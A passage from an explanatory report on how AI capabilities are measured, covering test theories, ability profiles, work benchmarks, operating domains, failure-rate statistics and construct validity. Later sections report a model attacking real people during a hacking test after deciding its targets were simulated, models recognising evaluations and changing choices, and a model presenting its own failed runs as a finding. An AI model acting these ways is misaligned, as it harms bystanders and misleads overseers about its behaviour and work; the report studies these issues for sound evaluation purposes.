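| Classical test theory | The average score on a given kind of question, apart from random error |
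| Item response theory | A position on a scale that also holds the difficulties of the questions |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Mastery of separate skills, with a list of the skills each question requires |
| Bayesian network of skills | Mastery of skills that also depend on one another |

Evaluators who report a plain percentage are using classical test theory, which defines capability as the average score on the test used. Under that theory, the fall from 64% to 36% in the example above is a real difference in capability, whereas under item response theory the capability has not changed. The claim that a score is not a capability therefore depends on item response theory, though that theory suits a buyer whose own questions will be easier or harder than the test's.

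A cognitive diagnostic model instead uses a system's answers to infer which skills it has. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A system with both skills may still slip, say one time in ten, and a system that lacks one of them may still guess correctly, say one time in five. A wrong answer is evidence that a skill is missing, but the evaluator needs questions that require only addition or only subtraction to find out which.

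All four theories treat the remaining errors as noise that averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the earlier conversation. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, and the same people or software usually wrote all the questions. A model that handles their style badly will do badly throughout the test, and adding more questions in that style will not correct the error. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking each question in several wordings, but they then have to assume that these resemble the wordings users would choose.

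To see how much the choice of theory matters, the researchers ran seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks from two benchmarks, with several wordings of each question. They analysed the results under each theory. Accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order, but item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not, and with fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a sarcasm task as on a task about whether any word in a list belongs to a category, but its estimated ability was higher on the word lists because those questions were harder.

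The two theories of separate skills disagreed more seriously. The tested models often failed at recommending films. The diagnostic model could explain this only by a low level of social reasoning. The network also included a skill called world knowledge, which could explain much of this failure, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. A claim that the tested models are weak at social reasoning would therefore depend on the researchers' own diagram of skills.

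Some developers would reply that a benchmark is only a quick engineering tool, useful as long as its scores rise when products improve. Jo and Wilson accept this use but note that people later cite the same scores as evidence of general progress. Others object that an evaluation should predict failures and user satisfaction in practice, whether or not anyone can interpret its scores. Jo and Wilson consider interpretation and prediction complementary. Their experiment shows that the theories disagree but gives no reason to prefer one. The focus on prediction provides a reason, because an evaluator can choose the theory that best predicts results on tasks the system has not yet tried.

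### LNE's five functions

Evaluators can also base a list of skills on how engineers build a machine. LNE, the French testing laboratory, sorts its evaluations by five functions: recognition, understanding, mission management, generation and learning. Avrin derives these functions from cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for building an intelligent system from parts, and illustrates them with the example of a robot that sees someone reach for a falling glass.

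| Function | What it produces in the example | A test that involves it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "Glass, falling" and "human arm, stretched" | Transcribing speech, scored by the rate of wrong, missing and extra words |
| Understanding | "The human tries to catch the falling glass" | Finding the logical links between parts of a document, scored by precision and recall |
| Mission management | The best path for catching the glass safely before it lands | Assisting a driver, scored by measures such as the time left before a collision |
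| Generation | The movement of the robot's arm and gripper | Stopping a loaded machine from full speed, scored by the distance it needs |
| Learning | A corrected way of calculating the movement, if the glass broke | Working out who speaks when in a series of recordings, scored by the final errors plus a penalty for asking the user for help |

The same job can require different functions. A system that looks up a fact in its own memory needs only mission management, which covers reasoning and decisions. If it has to find the fact in a text, it also needs recognition and understanding. A medical diagnosis may require only recognition, as when software classifies an image, or it may also require reasoning.

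Avrin argues that the functions do not overlap, because engineers would not pay for two components that do the same work. Each component can then have its own test, with known inputs and a reference for its outputs. His list of LNE projects supports this only in part. Recognition and generation are each tested alone, for example in plant detection and hoeing. Understanding, mission management and learning are tested only together with recognition, and usually with other functions too. A poor result for driver assistance could mean that a sensor missed a pedestrian or that the system made a bad decision about a pedestrian it had detected.

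If the system is a chain of separate components, the evaluator can narrow down the fault by giving the decision component a correct description of the scene. If the system still brakes too late, the fault lies in the decision component or in a later one. The evaluator cannot do this with a single network trained end to end, from camera image to brake. Training adjusts all the network's internal values together to reduce the error in the final output, and none of them has to represent "pedestrian" in a form that people could compare with a reference.

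Asking such a network to describe the scene would not solve the problem either, because a network that names every pedestrian correctly may still fail to brake for one. The evaluator can vary the scene, for example by making a pedestrian easier to see, and observe when the braking changes. This can suggest what went wrong, but it is an inference from the behaviour of the whole system rather than a measurement of one part.

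Many evaluators of language models therefore define capabilities by behaviour rather than by component. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists 14 of them, including reasoning, moral reasoning and theory of mind (inferring what others believe, want or feel), and describes them only by what a system observably does. Such categories are easier to compare with human abilities. In LNE's terms, they are mixtures of components. Avrin, for instance, breaks social interaction down into understanding, mission management and generation, so an evaluator who finds a model weak at social interaction still does not know which part to repair.

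### Ability profiles from rated demands

Zhou and colleagues combine behavioural categories with the logic of item response theory. But they use scales with written descriptions to rate what a question demands, rather than estimating its difficulty from the number of systems that fail it.

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions for each level. For example, the puzzle in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating records how hard the answer is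 to guess, since guessing at random gives a system a 25% chance of being right on a multiple-choice question with four options.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on every scale.
2. The system under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plots the share of correct answers at each level.
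4. A curve of the same shape as in item response theory is fitted to these points, and the level at which it crosses 50% is the system's ability.

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural science, which means that it fails half the time on questions at that level of difficulty. Copying the hardest questions many times would not change this figure, because the share of correct answers at level 5 would stay the same. The figure also does not depend on how other systems performed.

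The researchers applied the method to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required nearly 290,000 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample and then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

The researchers tested 15 language models: six OpenAI models (from the old Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama models, and four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. A model's ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better in logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is less certain because only about 300 questions tested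 it.

A profile can also explain a failure. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its strength on the third will not make up for that.

### Predicting success on new tasks

To test whether the ratings predict a model's success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier for each language model. The classifier used a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model they had trained to predict success from the full text.

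The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models and weighted towards the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual rates of success, so lower is better.

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
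|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Llama trained on the full text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, the rating-based predictor was no better than the trained Llama at separating successes from failures, though its probabilities were more accurate. It had a clear advantage on tasks left out of the training data. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.75, but the other two predictors did much worse. Average accuracy, the usual basis for expectations, cannot distinguish between questions because it gives each one the same chance of success.

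These figures are good evidence that the rated demands are related to what makes questions hard for language models. They are weaker evidence for the profiles, because the classifier learnt from the ratings and each model's past answers, not from the model's 18 ability scores. GPT-4o's results were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88. This may be partly because GPT-4o had rated the questions, although Llama-3.1-405B came close with 0.87.

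Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for predictions about these two models. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time. The improvement is considerable, but smaller than it appears from the 88% figure alone.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses scores for 21 models and finds that at least one has passed level 5 on every group of scales. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so scores beyond that level are extrapolations. The scales have no upper limit, but testing higher levels directly would require harder questions. The collection is also text-only, allows no tools, and has no results for Anthropic's Claude models.

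The same analysis identifies a weakness in how the method handles uneven abilities. For example, a system with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science would fail a question at level 4 for mathematics and level 3 for science, because it lacks the science. The method counts this as a failure in mathematics, since mathematics is the higher demand, and leaves the question out when it calculates the score for science. It also treats a question at level 5 on one scale and low on the others the same as a question at level 5 on every scale, although the second is surely harder.

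### The OECD's nine indicators

Policy makers need more than a collection of text questions, because they also want to know about robots and machine vision. The OECD project for which Avrin wrote his chapter published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The nine indicators cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and the highest corresponds to the full range of human ability.

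The OECD placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other five categories. It intends the levels to be compared with what jobs and school subjects require of people. Experts assign the levels by comparing the available evidence with written descriptions, not by applying a formula to test results. The levels can therefore cover abilities for which good benchmarks are scarce, such as manipulation, but they are also coarse and dependent on judgement, so two systems at level 3 may differ a great deal. The ratings would need regular revision to be useful for current systems.

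### From benchmark scores to work

Employers mostly want to know whether a system can do a particular job, and a high ability score shows this only if the job requires what the test measured. Some benchmarks address this problem by imitating work, though they vary in realism. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that the Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from real projects, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents.

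The research group Epoch AI also gave six leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the top scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

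A manager would still have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements, so 65% does not mean that they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, and this mistake made a main finding worthless, however many other requirements the work met.

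*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for newer models in November. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. A model can therefore lead such an index and still be unable to do this work without a person to correct it.

A single index also hides differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The overall ranking is therefore the wrong guide for a job with much programming and little mathematics. On Epoch's own mix of work in October, those two versions did equally well on average.

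Epoch's tasks are a particular mix from one small research organisation, and that mix changes as models improve. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks that a model has mastered lowers its average score without any change in the model, just as adding hard questions does.

Another work-based benchmark has a different mix of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. A firm that mainly needs software written would learn more from testing models on a sample of its own tasks than from the overall ranking.

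## Describing and reproducing the operating environment

A score applies to the conditions in which the evaluator tested the system. To judge whether it also applies to a particular street or call centre, a buyer needs to know which conditions the developer designed the system for. Engineers call a written statement of these conditions an operational design domain. The most detailed rules for writing one come from automated driving.

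### Writing the domain for a vehicle

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the domain as the operating conditions for which a driving system was built. These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. According to a UN working group's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a domain is specific to one feature of the vehicle, so a car can have one domain for motorway driving and another for parking itself.

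The developer first lists the factors that influence the system. ISO 34503, a standard published for this purpose (ISO, 2023), sorts them into scenery (fixed features such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). For each factor, the developer states which values are inside the domain, outside it, or allowed only under some further condition. The limits have to be objective, so a limit on rain should be a rate that a gauge can measure, such as 5 mm per hour, rather than a word like "moderate", which people may interpret differently.

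A domain for an imaginary shuttle bus in a business park might include these entries:

| Factor | Range inside the domain | Response outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped roads in the park with a limit of 30 km/h | Refuse the trip |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Stop in a safe place and wait |
| Light | At least 10 lux, from the sun or street lamps | Refuse to start, or stop if the lamps fail on the way |
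| Other road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no horses | Slow down, and stop if a horse comes within 30 metres |
| Data connection | Gaps of up to 2 seconds | Slow to 10 km/h, then stop |

The last column matters because conditions can change during a trip. EU rules use the term minimal risk manoeuvre for stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The vehicle can also respond less drastically, for example by lowering its top speed.

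ISO distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where the vehicle will run. If rain in the park exceeds 5 mm per hour on twelve days a year, the operator needs a plan for those days. ISO also acknowledges that no practical list covers everything that happens on a real road. This limits the fallback too, since a vehicle can check only for conditions that someone has listed.

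Developers have a reason to define the domain narrowly. According to an older page on LNE's services, they will be tempted to restrict an evaluation to the cases that make their product look best. A narrow domain is acceptable if the vehicle stays inside it, so ISO calls for test scenarios inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it. The tests outside the domain show whether the system refuses to start or hands over control when it should.

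In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft required manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic they designed the system for. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft contained no numerical pass mark. The United Nations (2026) circulated a related regulation on vehicle approval on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

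### The equivalent for chatbots and agents

Developers can write the same kind of table for a chatbot or a software agent, with users, languages, tools and permissions in place of roads and weather. Singapore AISI does not prescribe a format, but its advice on realistic tests names many of the factors, such as different kinds of user, direct and indirect requests, honest and malicious messages, and stored memories of earlier sessions. It also points out that a tool may return garbled data or become unavailable, so "tool not working" is a condition to test. For an agent that handles refunds, the table might read:

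| Factor | Range inside the domain | Response outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have signed in, asking about their own orders | Ask the person to sign in |
| Languages | English and French | Pass the conversation to an employee |
| Tools | Order database and refund tool, both working | Report the fault and promise nothing |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to €100 | Ask an employee for approval |
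| Subject | Orders, deliveries and refunds | Decline and suggest another contact |

Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. The payment software can block every refund above €100, whatever the model writes. But the model or a separate filter has to judge whether a message about a broken kettle is still a refund request or has become a request for legal advice, and both make mistakes. An evaluator should therefore record which limits ordinary software enforces and which the model has only been told to follow, and test the second kind with many messages close to the boundary.

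### Good results at two points

Avrin argues that an AI system that works at both ends of a factor's range may still fail in the middle, because its behaviour is "non-convex". In geometry, a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. The same idea applies to the set of conditions in which a system works. A camera may detect pedestrians when the sun is high, and also when it is below the horizon and the street lamps are lit, but miss them at a height in between, when a low sun shines straight into the lens.

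Glare has an obvious physical cause, but neural networks can also fail on inputs that look ordinary to people, such as the one variant of a spatial question that most models in Kelly and colleagues' test got wrong.

Avrin recommends smaller steps between test points the more unstable the system's behaviour is. However, an evaluator discovers the instability only by testing. One can start with large steps and add points wherever two neighbouring points give different results, but this will miss a narrow region of failure between two successes. Avrin adds that the degree of instability depends on the technology and the application, so an evaluator cannot determine from this recommendation alone how many points a given system needs.

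The number of points grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight factors with four levels each make 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. At one minute per test, a single vehicle would need 45 days of continuous testing. A ninth factor with four levels would increase that to six months.

Varying one factor at a time while keeping the others at a normal setting would take only 25 tests, but it would miss failures caused by combinations of factors. Suppose a shuttle detects 98% of pedestrians on a dry day, 97% on a rainy day and 96% on a dry night. The rate on a rainy night could still be 70%, because wet roads reflect the street lamps.

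### How many trials a low failure rate takes

An evaluator can avoid testing every combination by drawing test cases at random from the conditions of use. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3.

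| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average would still complete 1,000 trials without a failure about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

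A system that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. An evaluator who wants good systems to pass has to plan a longer test and allow a few failures.

The 3/n rule works however irregular the system's behaviour is, because it requires no assumption about behaviour between the tested points. But it bounds only the average failure rate over the conditions of use. If one of the 65,536 combinations always causes a failure and all combinations are equally common, a random test of 30,000 trials would miss that combination 63% of the time. The rule also requires independent trials, so 30,000 runs through the same simulated street would not be enough, just as ten plants in one photograph provide less evidence than ten plants in different photographs.

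### Choosing the cases

In combinatorial testing, the evaluator looks for harmful combinations by covering every combination of any two factors, rather than every combination of all eight. The eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 448. Each test case contains 28 of these combinations, one for each pair, so a well-chosen set of 32 cases is enough to include all 448. Such a set would contain a rainy night and would probably expose the fault in the shuttle.

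A set of 32 test cases could still miss a fault that requires three conditions, such as rain, darkness and a cyclist. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, so 32 cases leave out at least half of them. A set of 256 cases can cover every combination of three factors. The method works well if failures depend on only a few factors. That is plausible for ordinary software, in which a faulty rule usually refers to a few variables, but less certain for a neural network, where every part of the input can affect the output.

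The levels also leave out most of what happens on a road, because a table of conditions does not describe how events unfold. Scenario-based testing adds the behaviour of other road users. ISO's procedure starts from the domain, adds the behaviour wanted from the vehicle, and then specifies what the others do and what triggers it. The evaluator works from a description in words towards exact values:

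1. In words, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.
2. The evaluator gives each quantity a range, such as a shuttle speed of 10–30 km/h and a distance of 3–30 metres.
3. Each test then uses one value from each range, such as 30 km/h and 10 metres.

Simple physics helps to pick the values. Under the EU regulation, the time to collision in a crossing like this is the distance divided by the vehicle's speed. At 30 km/h and 10 metres, it is 1.2 seconds. A shuttle that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 4.3 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves about 0.7 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. This is a useful test because a good system should pass and a slow one will not. No system could stop in time at 30 km/h and 3 metres, and almost any system would pass at 10 km/h and 30 metres.

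The EU regulation also requires a mix of scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable traffic. Critical scenarios include very rare events and difficult conditions such as heavy rain or glare, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. The system's failure rate across this mix differs from its failure rate on the road, because the mix contains far more rare events than normal traffic does. To estimate the rate on the road, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs in traffic, and adds up the results.

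Testing a rare scenario directly can take far fewer trials than testing on random trips. Suppose low sun hides a pedestrian on one trip in 5,000. After 150 trials of that scenario without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2%, so it causes a failure on at most one trip in 250,000. Reaching the same limit with random trips would take 750,000 trips without a failure. The calculation depends on the estimate of one in 5,000 being accurate, and it leaves out any scenarios missing from the list. ISO requires evaluators to compare the set of scenarios with the domain to see which parts they have left untested, but this will not reveal a factor that the domain itself omits.

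### Datasets, simulators and test sites

The evaluator then has to recreate the chosen conditions. Avrin ranks three kinds of test environment from best (1) to worst (3), based on LNE's experience:

| Property | Dataset | Simulator | Physical test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage of many scenarios | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeatability | 1 (joint) | 1 (joint) | 3 |
| Low cost of each test | 2 | 1 | 3 |
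| Response to the system's actions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Producing new data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Staying up to date | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ranks do not show how far apart the options are, and the cost of a test excludes the cost of building the simulator. However, the ranks do show why no single environment is enough. A dataset of real street scenes is fairly realistic, but if the software brakes, the recorded video continues as if the car had not slowed down, so the dataset can test detection but not driving. A simulator calculates what happens after the car brakes, but its streets and pedestrians are artificial.

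LNE has platforms for virtual and physical tests, and one that combines them. Its simulation platform can test several million variations of an environment, roughly as many as eleven factors with four levels each would produce. It can also run copies of the software in parallel, and a thousand copies would complete the 65,536 one-minute tests in little more than an hour. But when LNE simulates the robot as well as its surroundings, it tests only the algorithm. An algorithm that makes the right decision in the simulator could make it too late on the robot's own, slower computer.

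To include such delays, LNE places the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen. A motion capture system follows the robot, and a digital copy makes the same movements in the simulated scene, which changes accordingly. Engineers call this hardware in the loop. It reveals the effects of the robot's actual computing power and battery, and the laboratory can change the scene without building anything. However, the robot can't move faster than in real life, so each test takes longer than in pure simulation. The sensors also receive a projection rather than the real scene, so a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would measure the distance to the screen unless the laboratory fed it artificial signals.

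On the physical platform, the robot crosses rough ground, finds its way through mazes, and turns handles and valves, while cameras track its movements. A climatic chamber sets the temperature. LNE's older page also mentions salt spray, vibration and shocks, which help establish the limits at which a machine stops working. These tests also help define the operating domain, because a developer who claims that a robot works down to −10 °C needs to have tested it at that temperature.

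It makes sense to search for failures in simulation first, then repeat the suspicious cases with the real hardware, and save the expensive physical tests for the most important cases and for checking the simulator.

### From simulation to reality

A simulator can make a task easier or harder than it is in reality. It may leave out the reflections that confuse a real camera, or draw pedestrians so crudely that the software misses people it would detect in the street. To check for these errors, the evaluator runs the same scenarios in the simulator and in the real world and compares the results case by case, because overall failure rates can match even when different scenarios fail. For example, a shuttle might fail 10 of 100 scenarios in the simulator and 10 of the same 100 on a track. If only two of the failures are the same, the simulator is nearly useless for finding dangerous situations.

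Under the draft UN rules that Sidley describes, manufacturers seeking approval combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads, and must show that the simulation is credible and that they understand its limits. The authorities may ask for further tests. A simulator that matches track results in dry weather may still be inaccurate in rain, so the evidence has to cover the operating conditions for which the manufacturer uses the simulator.

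The same gap exists for software agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The simulation was a good guide to the real incident in that the model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

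Questioning the model predicted its behavior less reliably. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. To find out what an agent will do, an evaluator therefore has to let it act in an environment with the same tools and information as the real one.

### Systems that recognise a test

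Unlike a shuttle's brakes, which work the same way on a test track as on a road, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and may behave differently because of them. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

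The 96% does not mean that the model was sure, or that it acted differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results any less useful.

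Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. It examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during Anthropic's behavioural audits, and in 43% of the transcripts found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, these figures provide little information about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

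A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly affect the statistics. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without misbehaving, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of those trials but would rarely suspect one in real use, only the other 40 resemble real use, and they give an upper limit of about 7%. If it suspected a test just as often in real use, the trials would still be representative in this respect. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use as well as in trials.

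To measure how much the suspicion affects the model's behaviour, evaluators could give it the same tasks in more and less realistic versions, assigned at random, and compare the results. Comparing the 960 trials with the 40 would not settle the question, because the 40 may have involved different tasks. Reproducing the real tools, memory and filters, as Singapore AISI advises, also helps, but the isolation that protects live accounts during a test may be a sign that the situation is artificial.

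A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. Mythos 5 attacked real targets after reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

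## Measuring properties that are hard to define

The buyer and the evaluator of a shuttle bus will usually agree on what counts as a missed pedestrian, but they may disagree on what makes an AI system fair, safe or good at reasoning. No instrument can measure these properties directly. Social scientists call such properties constructs. They have long measured constructs such as intelligence, ideology and social class, and AI evaluators have begun to borrow their methods.

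### From a word to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. Its main example is measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by the word | Any text that demeans any group |
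| Precise definition | The chosen meaning, its observable signs, and a rule for combining them | Text that likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases, with all occurrences added up |
| Measuring instrument | The people, software and instructions that produce the numbers | Trained annotators with written guidelines and examples |
| Score | The result for a particular sample | For instance, 14 occurrences in 1,000 outputs |

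Every step involves a choice that changes the score. Naming three groups leaves out all the others. Sociolinguists, members of the groups and paid crowdworkers may count different things. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training.

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument because people without technical training can discuss a definition. Someone with a disability might point out, for example, that the definition omits the common pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". That person would find it much harder to spot the same gap in scoring software.

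Evaluators often build a test for a broad concept without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, defined the term only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group was a stereotype. Even a property that sounds technical needs a definition. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, an evaluator has to decide how long a match must be to count. Requiring 50 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 30 can lower the measured rate of repetition but cannot raise it.

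### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that rates teachers by the changes in their pupils' test results. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was unreliable.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can produce reliable scores and still have low validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, each providing different evidence.

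| Kind of validity | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measure and its scores look plausible? | A measure of demeaning text ignores common slurs |
| Content | Does it cover all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else? | A measure of reoffending counts new arrests, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher scores badly although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praise her work |
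| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other constructs? | A score for demeaning text rises with any hostile text, even if no group is mentioned |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | Patients with the same score for care needs are not equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what is already known about the construct? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but the outputs they complain about score no higher than others |
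| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers drill pupils for the test because their jobs depend on the results |

The patients in the table are from a real case. US health systems used software to select patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were meant for those with the greatest needs, but the software predicted future costs instead. People with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with better access. According to an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients one such system selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

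An ordinary performance test could easily have missed this. If the evaluator had compared predicted costs with actual costs, the software might have scored very well, because the reference contained the same mistake as the software.

Convergent validity can mislead for a similar reason. In COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this would not show that any of them measures crime.

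### Topic Detection and Tracking

In NIST's campaign on news topics, systems had to sort a stream of news stories into groups, one for each topic. The labels were fairly reliable, but Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues (1999) wrote in *NIST's 1998 Topic Detection and Tracking Evaluation (TDT2)* that the definition of "topic" was fundamental and that nobody had fully resolved it. The campaign defined a topic as a "seminal" event or activity together with everything directly related to it, so Hurricane Mitch was a topic but hurricanes in general were not.

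The 25–30 annotators received a written description of each topic and rules for each type of event, such as elections or crimes. *Quality Control in Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Judges* (Strassel, Graff and colleagues, 2000) reports kappas of 0.59–0.89 for the first collection of stories and 0.72–0.86 for the next. The written descriptions probably improved agreement a great deal. In another task, annotators judged whether two stories shared a topic without a description of it. Colleagues rechecked 521 pairs that had been judged unrelated and changed the answer for about 28%. These were difficult cases, chosen because a search engine had rated the stories as similar, so the figure overstates the disagreement on ordinary pairs.

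Consistent labels did not make the topics useful to readers. A University of Massachusetts team had one of the best systems in the evaluations and installed it for intelligence analysts (Allan, Harding and colleagues, in *Taking Topic Detection From Evaluation to Practice*). The system put each new story in the group with the most similar earlier story. Two sports reports might match because they named the same team, and one of them might then match a financial report because both contained some other name. These chains produced groups of nearly 1,000 almost random stories.

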